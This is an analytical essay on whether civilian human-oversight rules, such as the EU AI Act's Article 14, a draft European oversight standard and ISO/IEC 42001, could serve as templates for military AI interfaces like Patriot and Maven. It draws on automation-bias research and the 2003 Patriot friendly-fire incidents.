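# Civilian Human Oversight Standards as Templates for Military AI Interfaces

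## Why compare weapon interfaces with civilian oversight rules?

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor an automated system, judge its output, and disregard, correct or stop it. Civilian regulators and standards bodies have written detailed rules for it, covering products as different as airliners and software that sorts job applications. Armed forces face the same problem at the weapon interface, which consists of the displays, alerts, controls and dialogue through which a person supervises or directs a weapon, or the software that proposes its targets. That person is the operator. The commander, who sets the mission and its limits, may be somewhere else. Civilian rule-makers did not have weapons in mind, and the European Union's AI Act expressly excludes military systems. Whether any of the civilian rules fit a weapon depends first on what an operator sees and does.

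### Two weapon interfaces

The US Army's Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that can fire automatically. Three soldiers run it from a van called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their roles. A tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, is responsible for the crew and normally makes the decision to fire. A tactical control assistant switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch. A communications operator passes reports and keeps the log.

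The officer and the assistant watch a map of the airspace that shows the radar's detections, called tracks, as symbols. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) analysed a console that showed friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red. In the study's timeline, the officer has ten to sixty seconds after the radar detects a ballistic missile to verify the launch, the predicted point of impact and the track's identity.

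If the operator does nothing in those seconds, whether Patriot fires depends on a mode setting. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

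A target-nomination system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve or reject. The Pentagon's main one is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its interface. Image-recognition models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. When the user picks one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

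Here a person must act before any weapon is launched, but people act very often. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, and growth in users from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force, but many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. The published figures do not include the time spent checking each target or the number of mistakes.

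### In the loop and on the loop

A person is usually said to be "in the loop" when the system does nothing until they act, and "on the loop" when it acts unless they intervene. Military writers do not use the terms consistently. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person in the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, and the person on the loop control only over its planning. Most people would say that an operator who can only stop a launch is on the loop, but that operator is hard to place in Cowen and Williams's scheme.

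*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner definition based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. An older scale of automation treats "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time" as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two. Patriot's operator is in the loop in one of the system's two modes and on the loop in the other.

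Whether the user is in the loop also depends on which step is being described. A Maven user is in the loop for the strike, since no strike goes ahead without the user's order. But the software decides by default which objects in the video get a yellow box, and the user can at best correct it. An object the software never boxed may never come to the user's attention.

Neither position guarantees oversight. Baum and Laux read the demand for effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system, and who can intervene and substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without thinking is in the loop but does not oversee the system. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the same point about targeting at a congressional hearing in September 2026: "The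 approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Mysyshyn told lawmakers the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as a corrective role. This definition is somewhat artificial for weapons, where the operator who approves a target may also be the only person checking the software. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that an overseer who takes part in a process loses some critical distance from it.

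They also separate corrections by when they happen. A person can intervene live, review logs afterwards and change how the system behaves next time, or set limits before it runs. Their example of setting limits in advance is a car's emergency brake. It works too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the distance at which it triggers. An air-defence crew facing a ballistic missile is in a similar situation.

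### Automation bias

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an everyday example. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software. Although he knew the product far better than most drivers, he reported that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

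McNeill made an error of omission when he did nothing because the car raised no alarm. The opposite, an error of commission, is following a machine's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues find this error in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of the 2003 Iraq war. They write that in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator gave the required confirmation to engage a wrongly identified track.

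Patriot crews do not rate the danger of automation bias highly. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission, with 8 the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, at 6.9. The warrant officers, who are the technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others. The groups were too small to compare statistically, but the pattern is consistent with a bias that people rarely notice in themselves.

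Distrusting automated systems can also lead to fatal errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one.

### Three kinds of civilian instrument

The civilian rules on oversight differ in what they cover and in how they bind.

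The AI Act is a law on products. It places duties on the provider, who puts an AI system on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. The provider must design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it. Public authorities can fine a company that fails to comply and force its product off the market.

ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards organisations published in 2023, is a management system standard. It sets out how an organisation should run its processes, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and when management reviews the results. Following it is generally voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it conforms. The audit covers how the company works, so a buyer learns little from it about whether a particular alarm is audible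 or screen readable.

An airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, which include rules on flight-deck controls, displays and alerts. Until the authority is satisfied, the aircraft is largely limited to test flights. Certification in this sense is a finding by an authority independent of the design team, made before the product enters service.

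A defence ministry could easily copy the wording of any of these instruments, but it would still lack the market authority, auditor or aviation regulator that enforces that wording.

### A test for borrowing

Patriot's own history shows how borrowing can go wrong. Hawley once asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer replied that the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The logic suited Safeguard. Hawley's early studies supported the view that it did not suit Patriot against conventional air threats, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on that mode all the same, without fully grasping how far Patriot's surroundings differed from Safeguard's. Anyone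 who proposes to use a civilian rule for weapons can look for such differences with three questions:

1. What risk does the provision address?
2. What does it assume about the time available, the environment and the user?
3. Do those assumptions hold in combat?

Safeguard was built to stop nuclear warheads, and almost any mistaken launch was tolerable compared with letting one through. Patriot's crews also had to avoid shooting down their own side. The assumption about time still held for Patriot, because when its crews began to engage ballistic missiles in 1991, the process was too fast for a person to take part in each step. The assumption about the environment failed because Patriot works in lower, busier airspace. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count for the first 30 days of the 2003 war: nine ballistic missile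 attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. The assumption about the user also failed, because Patriot needed people who could catch a misidentified track, and after 1991 the Army had reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in that war, killing three airmen. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders improvised a safeguard. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, they fired. The interceptor was launched at a ballistic missile that did not exist,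 and it hit the F-18. The safeguard had depended on a busy officer remembering which mode the system was in.

Safeguard and Patriot at least belonged to the same army. Applying a rule written for hospitals or airliners to a weapon is a bigger change of setting. The answers can also differ between weapon interfaces. A team using Maven to plan a next-day strike on a fixed building has time that a Patriot crew lacks, unless its commanders choose to shorten it.

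### Reasons to borrow, and reasons to refuse

The main attraction of civilian rules is the experience behind them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. Twelve years later an Army investigator told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Aviation has also dealt with design choices that weapons designers now face. Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose aircraft enforce limits the pilot cannot exceed, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to crews. Military terms can be very loose by comparison. US air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined, and Hawley found that in practice it could mean little more than having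 somebody at the console.

Loosely defined terms matter because practice determines what they mean. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argues from a study of 28 air-defence systems that decades of automation have gradually reduced people's control over particular uses of force. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, makes a related argument that military AI should be certified before the contract is awarded, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

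Some companies also supply both civilian and military buyers. Palantir sells the platform behind Maven's language tools to commercial customers, and the language model in those tools has been Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose product. CSIS adds that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company that has to document oversight for a civilian buyer could presumably reuse part of that work for a military one.

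The case against the comparison starts with the danger of delay. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get it, and Hawley judged that this took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Bertuccelli argued that a mistaken launch might kill fewer than ten people, while a missed missile could kill thousands.

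Civilian rules also rarely have to account for an enemy who studies the interface in order to defeat it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to constant supervision of autonomous weapons because the more a weapon depends on continual observation and immediate intervention, the more openings an adversary has to attack it, for instance with electronic warfare. It proposes encoding the commander's objectives, constraints and failsafes in the mission orders instead, which in Baum and Laux's terms moves the correction to before the system runs. This is a serious argument against any rule that presupposes a live link to the weapon, but a much weaker one against a rule that the screen must make the current mode obvious. Such a rule might have helped the tactical director in April 2003.

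## What does the EU AI Act require, and why does it stop at weapons?

The AI Act's rules on human oversight are in Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, credit scoring, asylum and policing.

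Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. They also point out that a provider whose system has an Annex III use can avoid this classification by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and no authority reviews that decision before the product goes on sale.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

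The first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Providers must design for this, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools" (European Commission, *Article 14*). In principle, a provider that puts a capable model behind an unreadable screen would therefore break the law. But the paragraph sets no measurable standard, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to spot an error or how many alerts one person can reasonably handle.

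AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has written a non-binding guide to the article that uses the example of a smart insulin pump to explain why oversight is needed. A fault in the device corrupts the patient's blood readings, the software proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. The software may be working as designed. A doctor who saw only the proposed dose might have approved it, so an oversight interface has to show some of the software's inputs as well as its output.

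Paragraph 2 says that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 14* gives the Act's definitions of both terms. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse is any other use that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Combining automatic mode with launchers on standby, as Patriot commanders did in 2003, was arguably misuse of this kind, and a designer working under paragraph 2 would have had to consider it.

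The list of risks cannot be applied to weapons unchanged, because a weapon is meant to endanger the health and safety of the people it is aimed at. A military version would have to be narrower and name, for example, harm to civilians or friendly forces.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures such as a stop control into the product "when technically feasible". It can also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a qualified person check every rejected job application. The article does not rank these options, so a provider can apparently leave much of the work to its customers, as long as it identifies the measures before the product goes on sale. Putting Patriot launchers on standby was a deployer's measure that nobody had identified in advance.

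As a rule of thumb, AESIA's guide recommends stricter verification and governance for systems that people are less able to oversee. It also distinguishes three approaches to oversight. People can take part in every decision cycle, which AESIA considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. They can monitor the system's operation and intervene. Or they can exercise "human command", which means deciding when and how to use the system. Human command resembles the role of a military commander who sets the limits of a mission.

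Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly, with whatever tools are available for that;
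- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

AESIA groups points (a) and (c) under understanding the system, and the other three under the overseer's independence from it. Patriot soldiers would probably rank understanding first, since those Drzymala and colleagues interviewed worried far more about an incomplete understanding of the system than about automation bias.

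Point (e) assumes that a safe state exists, which depends on the world outside the interface. A safe state is easy to find for software that sorts job applications, because the applications can wait. It is harder to find for an insulin pump, because the patient still needs insulin. An air-defence battery that halts while missiles are approaching is not in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only rule in Article 14 that specifies a number of people.

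The two-person rule is the part of the article closest to identifying a target, because someone may act against a particular person on the strength of a machine's match. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the areas in which a state is most likely to use force on the basis of a match. If legislators thought two independent checks could be too much for a border post, armed forces will raise the same objection.

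### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 is mostly about the product. Article 26 places the corresponding duty on the user, or deployer, who must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The authority requirement is easy to overlook, but a clerk who understands the software perfectly and still needs a manager's permission to reject its advice does not meet it.

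According to VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, the deployer must also follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, check that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

This division of labour between software companies and their customers makes sense in a market, because a company does not know how a hospital staffs its night shifts and the hospital cannot redesign the software's screen. It works less well for problems caused by screen design and staffing together.

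### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that point (b), which names automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible, and it had called for "safety by design". None of this reached the final recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.

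Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that awareness of automation bias does little about its causes. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment, and how the interface presents information. The deployer controls most of these factors, while the provider controls the interface and the manual. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness on the provider alone, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers also have the duty by implication, because nobody can judge what training and support are "necessary" without looking at Article 14. This is plausible, but no court has had the chance to confirm it.

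The gap would matter for a weapon. The US Army made automation bias more likely when it cut its Patriot crews' training and experience after 1991, and no notice from the manufacturer could have made up for the cuts.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to put a warning in the manual. They argue that paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure should count only if it works. That is the better reading of the text, but it is hard to enforce. An authority would have to show that automation bias had occurred, which is rarely possible from a single decision. Re-running the situation as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the system's records, such as time stamps showing how quickly the overseer approved each item. The Pentagon's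 published figures on Maven do not include these approval times.

It is also hard to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider declares its software fair if it selects each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The software then invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The human overseer lets the result stand. The overseer might have shown automation bias or might have considered the result and judged it fair, and EU discrimination law does not settle the matter by statistics alone. The truth is sometimes easier to establish for weapons. Investigators could determine that the objects Patriot hit in 2003 were a Tornado and an F-18, though they cannot always do the same for a building full of people.

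Too much distrust also causes errors. A provider that wants to protect itself could design the interface to encourage doubt, and overseers would then reject good advice along with bad. This would harm the deployer and the people whom the decisions affect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have accepted such errors in order to keep people in charge. In air defence, rejecting a correct warning could lead to the destruction of a city block, so a military rule on automation bias would have to address both too much trust and too much distrust.

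They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on all relevant biases, not just automation bias. Ideally, someone would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for such an expensive requirement. A checklist of causes and remedies would be cheaper.

### The draft standard

CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that write Europe's harmonised technical standards, are preparing one on human oversight, numbered prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft). Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the law. Companies can comply by other means, but they then have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

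In December 2025 AESIA still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The first part, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, now covers only logging, and oversight has its own part. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector, so the same clauses have to work for both insulin pumps and exam-grading software.

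DIN, the German standards institute, sells the draft for about €105, but its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a free table of contents. The headings show which matters the drafters treated separately, but not how strict each requirement is. The table below matches the headings by subject to the paragraphs of Article 14.

| Article 14 | Clause headings in the draft on the same subject |
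| --- | --- |
| (2) Risks | Identification of risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; overload and conflict |
| (3)(a) Measures built in by the provider | Selection and documentation of measures; technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention |
| (3)(b) Measures left to the deployer | Conditions for such measures; limitations on residual risk; notifications |
| (4)(a) Monitoring | Retrospective review; alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
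| (4)(b) Automation bias | Awareness; testing |
| (4)(c) Interpreting output | Support for interpretation; training material |
| (4)(d) Setting output aside | Disregard; override; reverse |
| (4)(e) Stopping | Safe state transition |
| (5) Biometric identification | Technical prevention of unreviewed outputs; reviewers' independence and competency |

The most interesting heading for weapons is "reaction timeframe". Article 14 does not mention how long a person has to react, although a right to intervene is of little use if the harm happens first. The draft addresses reaction time as part of risk management, before the provider selects any measures. An analysis of Patriot's interface would have to begin with the few seconds its officer may have to assess a ballistic missile.

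Two headings later, the draft covers "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so it allows for civilian products that are also too fast for anyone to correct. People who doubt that civilian rules can apply to combat often assume that such rules were written for users with plenty of time, which may be true of Article 14 but is less true of the draft. A weapons designer would most want to copy or reject the rules on what a provider must do instead when nobody can intervene.

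"Overload and conflict" also has a military counterpart. A person who can carefully check a few proposed targets can barely check a few hundred, and the software does not automatically slow down when its user falls behind.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three classes: retrospective review of what the system has already done, alert-triggered intervention, and continuous monitoring. The class a provider chooses matters a great deal for automation bias. A person who waits for alerts will miss whatever the system fails to flag, and a person who watches a reliable system for hours will struggle to stay attentive. Retrospective review avoids both problems but comes too late for anyone harmed by the first mistake. The draft has no separate class for limits set before the system runs.

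The draft also distinguishes between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14 groups together. In the ordinary sense of these words, a loan officer using a bank's credit-scoring software *disregards* the score by deciding without it, *overrides* it by approving a loan that the software refused, and *reverses* it by withdrawing a refusal that the bank has already sent. A target-nomination system could let an operator disregard a proposed target by ignoring it or override it by reclassifying it, but a strike cannot be reversed once it has been carried out.

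The draft's table of contents includes the heading "Testing for automation bias", which goes further than the awareness that Article 14 requires and which Laux and Ruschemeier had hardly expected. But both clauses on the bias begin on page 21, as does the next subject, so they can only be a few paragraphs long, while the clauses on biometric identification take up more than two pages. It seems unlikely that the draft sets out a test in much detail. AESIA's guide has a section on "forced error" under the heading of awareness. If that means planting deliberate mistakes to see whether the overseer notices, it would be one way to run such a test.

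"Limitations on residual risk", in the part on deployers' measures, could narrow the gap in paragraph 3. It suggests that there is a limit to how much risk a provider may pass on to its customers, even if it gives them instructions.

### When the duties begin

The draft's public enquiry in Germany opened with its publication on 7 August 2026 and closed on 7 October, according to DIN. The standard is not yet final. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, listed one published harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for AI providers. The rest were still in development.

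A draft of that first standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared in Slovenia with a date of January 2026, and the finished version came out in October. If the oversight standard takes about as long, it will be ready around May 2027. It could be ready sooner, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards, which lets a draft skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so if the oversight draft takes this route, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

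On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Delays to the standards have also delayed the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline lists this as one reason why the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council and the Parliament adopted this amending law on 29 May 2026. Article 14, whose wording did not change, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A ministry that copied it today would be copying a rule that no authority has ever enforced.

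### Why the Act stops at weapons

No later date applies to weapons, because Article 2(3) excludes them altogether. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) quotes the provision, which exempts systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private arms manufacturer as well as a ministry.

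*Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains why the Act excludes military and national security uses. For national security, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes this the sole responsibility of each member state, and the specific nature and operational needs of the work. For defence, it cites the treaty's separate chapter on the member states' policies and the EU's common one. These policies are also subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

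The recital's reasons for the military exclusion are mostly about who may make the rules and which body of law they belong to. They do not include any claim that a readable display or a trained overseer would be useless on a weapon, so the exclusion is poor evidence against applying civilian oversight standards to military systems. It also does not prevent a defence ministry from voluntarily adopting the contents of Article 14.

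The third reason also leaves out the fact that the main treaties on the conduct of war contain no rules on what an operator's screen must show. Constantino and van der Linden list these treaties, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 to a 2005 protocol on an additional protective emblem. The treaties govern whom and what an armed force may attack, and how it must treat those in its power.

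### Three test cases

If a company writes targeting software only for an army, the Act does not apply at any stage, from development to use. EU funding does not change this. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes FaRADAI, an €18 million European Defence Fund project to develop AI that can adapt to military environments where data are scarce. The exclusion covers such work as long as its purpose remains exclusively military.

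In the second case, an army uses a civilian system. Suppose a European army buys face-recognition software on the civilian market and uses it to look for wanted fighters in drone footage. To sell the software to civilian customers, the provider would have had to support the check by two people. Under Recital 24, the army's use is outside the Act whether or not anyone modifies the software, so the army may act on a match that only one person has glanced at. The software may still include features for a second check, but the army doesn't have to use them. Besliu reports a similar case outside the EU, in which Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used face recognition from the company Corsight, alongside Google Photos, to help identify potential targets.

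In the third case, a police force borrows an army's surveillance software for a weekend of expected riots. Even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act, and Recital 24 makes the organisation that uses it responsible for compliance, unless the system already complies. Constantino and van der Linden think it would probably count as high-risk. It would then have to meet all the requirements and carry the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU law. They ask what would guarantee this. The police did not design the interface and may have no right to see how the developer trained the model. If the software recognises faces, national law may also exempt them from the second check.

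Recital 24 also covers products sold from the start for both civilian and military use. The provider must comply with the Act, although the army's own use remains exempt. This is the most direct way Article 14 could influence a weapon interface. A company that sells one platform to hospitals and armies would have to build in the means of oversight for the hospitals, and the armies would receive them too. But the company could presumably leave them out by making a separate military version.

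### The argument over the exclusion

Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the treaty required the exclusion. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on telecommunications companies that stored personal data for national security reasons. The EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's national security clause does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Because the case concerned duties on private companies, it better supports rules for firms that sell military AI than rules for the soldiers who use it.

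The reasons may not have been only legal. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, Torregrosa Basco (2026) recounts that some member states objected late in the negotiations that the restrictions would make European companies less competitive. In her account, these objections led to significant changes to the text on military uses. Although her paper comes from Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, she describes the outcome as "a near-complete lack of regulation" of AI in warfare.

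International law does apply, but Constantino and van der Linden have little confidence in its enforcement. If a tribunal acts, it usually does so years later, when it can do little for the victims. Article 14 is meant to prevent harm by regulating how the product is designed.

Other critics worry about military systems that later enter civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that it is too late to assess a system when it enters the civilian market, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX fears that systems trained on classified or skewed data will fail to meet civilian standards. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, added that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both civilian and military uses. He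 is right that the exclusion itself has no such category, though Recital 24 addresses much of the issue.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI has no rules. He called armed forces' procurement, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory", since a supplier that ignores them does not get the contract. Constantino and van der Linden give a related example from the Netherlands, where the law on the intelligence services already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They concede that Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act might add little there, but other member states may have nothing comparable. They also mention the argument that if AI could improve military decisions, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

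Gambula's point is a good answer to the charge that there is a regulatory vacuum, but it does not show that the existing rules cover the same things as Article 14. The Patriot missile system also went through military procurement, and that did not prevent the accidents of 2003.

Torregrosa Basco thinks that a full military counterpart to the AI Act would probably need a new treaty, because defence remains a national power. But she argues that the EU could regulate how companies develop and sell military AI without one, because it already legislates on research, technology, trade and the internal market. It could also attach conditions to its own defence funding. So far the Commission has taken a narrow view of its role. A spokesperson told Besliu that the European Defence Fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU institution tracks what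 happens to the systems after the projects end. Gambula pointed to European frameworks that could serve as a shared baseline, such as the reference system for defence standards, but each member state decides whether to adopt them.

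## What do the ISO/IEC AI standards ask of an organisation?

Unlike the AI Act, the international standards on AI do not exclude military use. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is open to any organisation that provides or uses AI, "regardless of size, type and nature". Its definition of an organisation includes public authorities and parts of larger bodies, so an arms manufacturer, a defence ministry or a single air-defence brigade could all adopt it. The standard covers how to manage AI but contains very little guidance on designing a weapon interface.

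### How a management system works

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as the widely used quality management standard ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation that follows it repeats a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting.

Suppose a company that makes consoles for air-defence batteries wants to follow the standard. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its AI systems against them, and chooses measures, called controls, to deal with the risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's Annex A, grouped under nine objectives. The company can leave some out or add its own, but it has to justify its selection in a document called a statement of applicability.

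Once the controls are in place, the company monitors the results, audits itself and reports to management. If it finds that it has broken a requirement, it has to remove the cause. When a batch of consoles goes out with an outdated manual, for example, the company has to replace the manuals and find out how the old version got into the boxes.

An accredited certification body can then audit the company. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors' competence in AI, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) from EVS, Estonia's standards organisation.

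The standard leaves the company a lot of freedom. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as "light on detail". In the standard, "effectiveness" means only how far an organisation has carried out its plans and achieved the results it planned. Laux and Ruschemeier, by contrast, read "effective" oversight in the AI Act as oversight that works. A company that planned only to brief every operator on automation bias, and did so, could be effective in the ISO sense even if the operators went on trusting the console too much.

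### The controls that affect oversight

Annex B gives guidance on each control, but none of its headings in ISO/IEC's final draft mentions human oversight. The US standards institute NIST has matched that draft to its own framework for managing AI risk. The NIST item on roles in human oversight corresponds to several scattered clauses, including those on staff competence, human resources, responsible development and the objectives of responsible use. An organisation that wanted a counterpart to Article 14 would have to assemble it from these clauses.

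One control covers roles and responsibilities, and the next covers the reporting of concerns. A reporting procedure would at least have given Hawley an official recipient for his 1992 warning about Patriot, though it could not have made the Army agree with him.

Another group of controls, on impact assessment, requires the organisation to identify, evaluate and address the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. For a weapon, these would have to include the effects on civilians near a target and on friendly pilots. Such people also count as "interested parties", the standard's term for anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. But the organisation decides which of the interested parties' requirements its management system will address, so a ministry could leave civilians' requirements to its legal advisers.

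Two companion documents go into more depth. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, helps an organisation decide how much and what kind of risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42005 is a method for assessing how an individual AI system affects people and society, which is closer to the level of a particular weapon. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), both are guidance, and an organisation cannot be certified against either.

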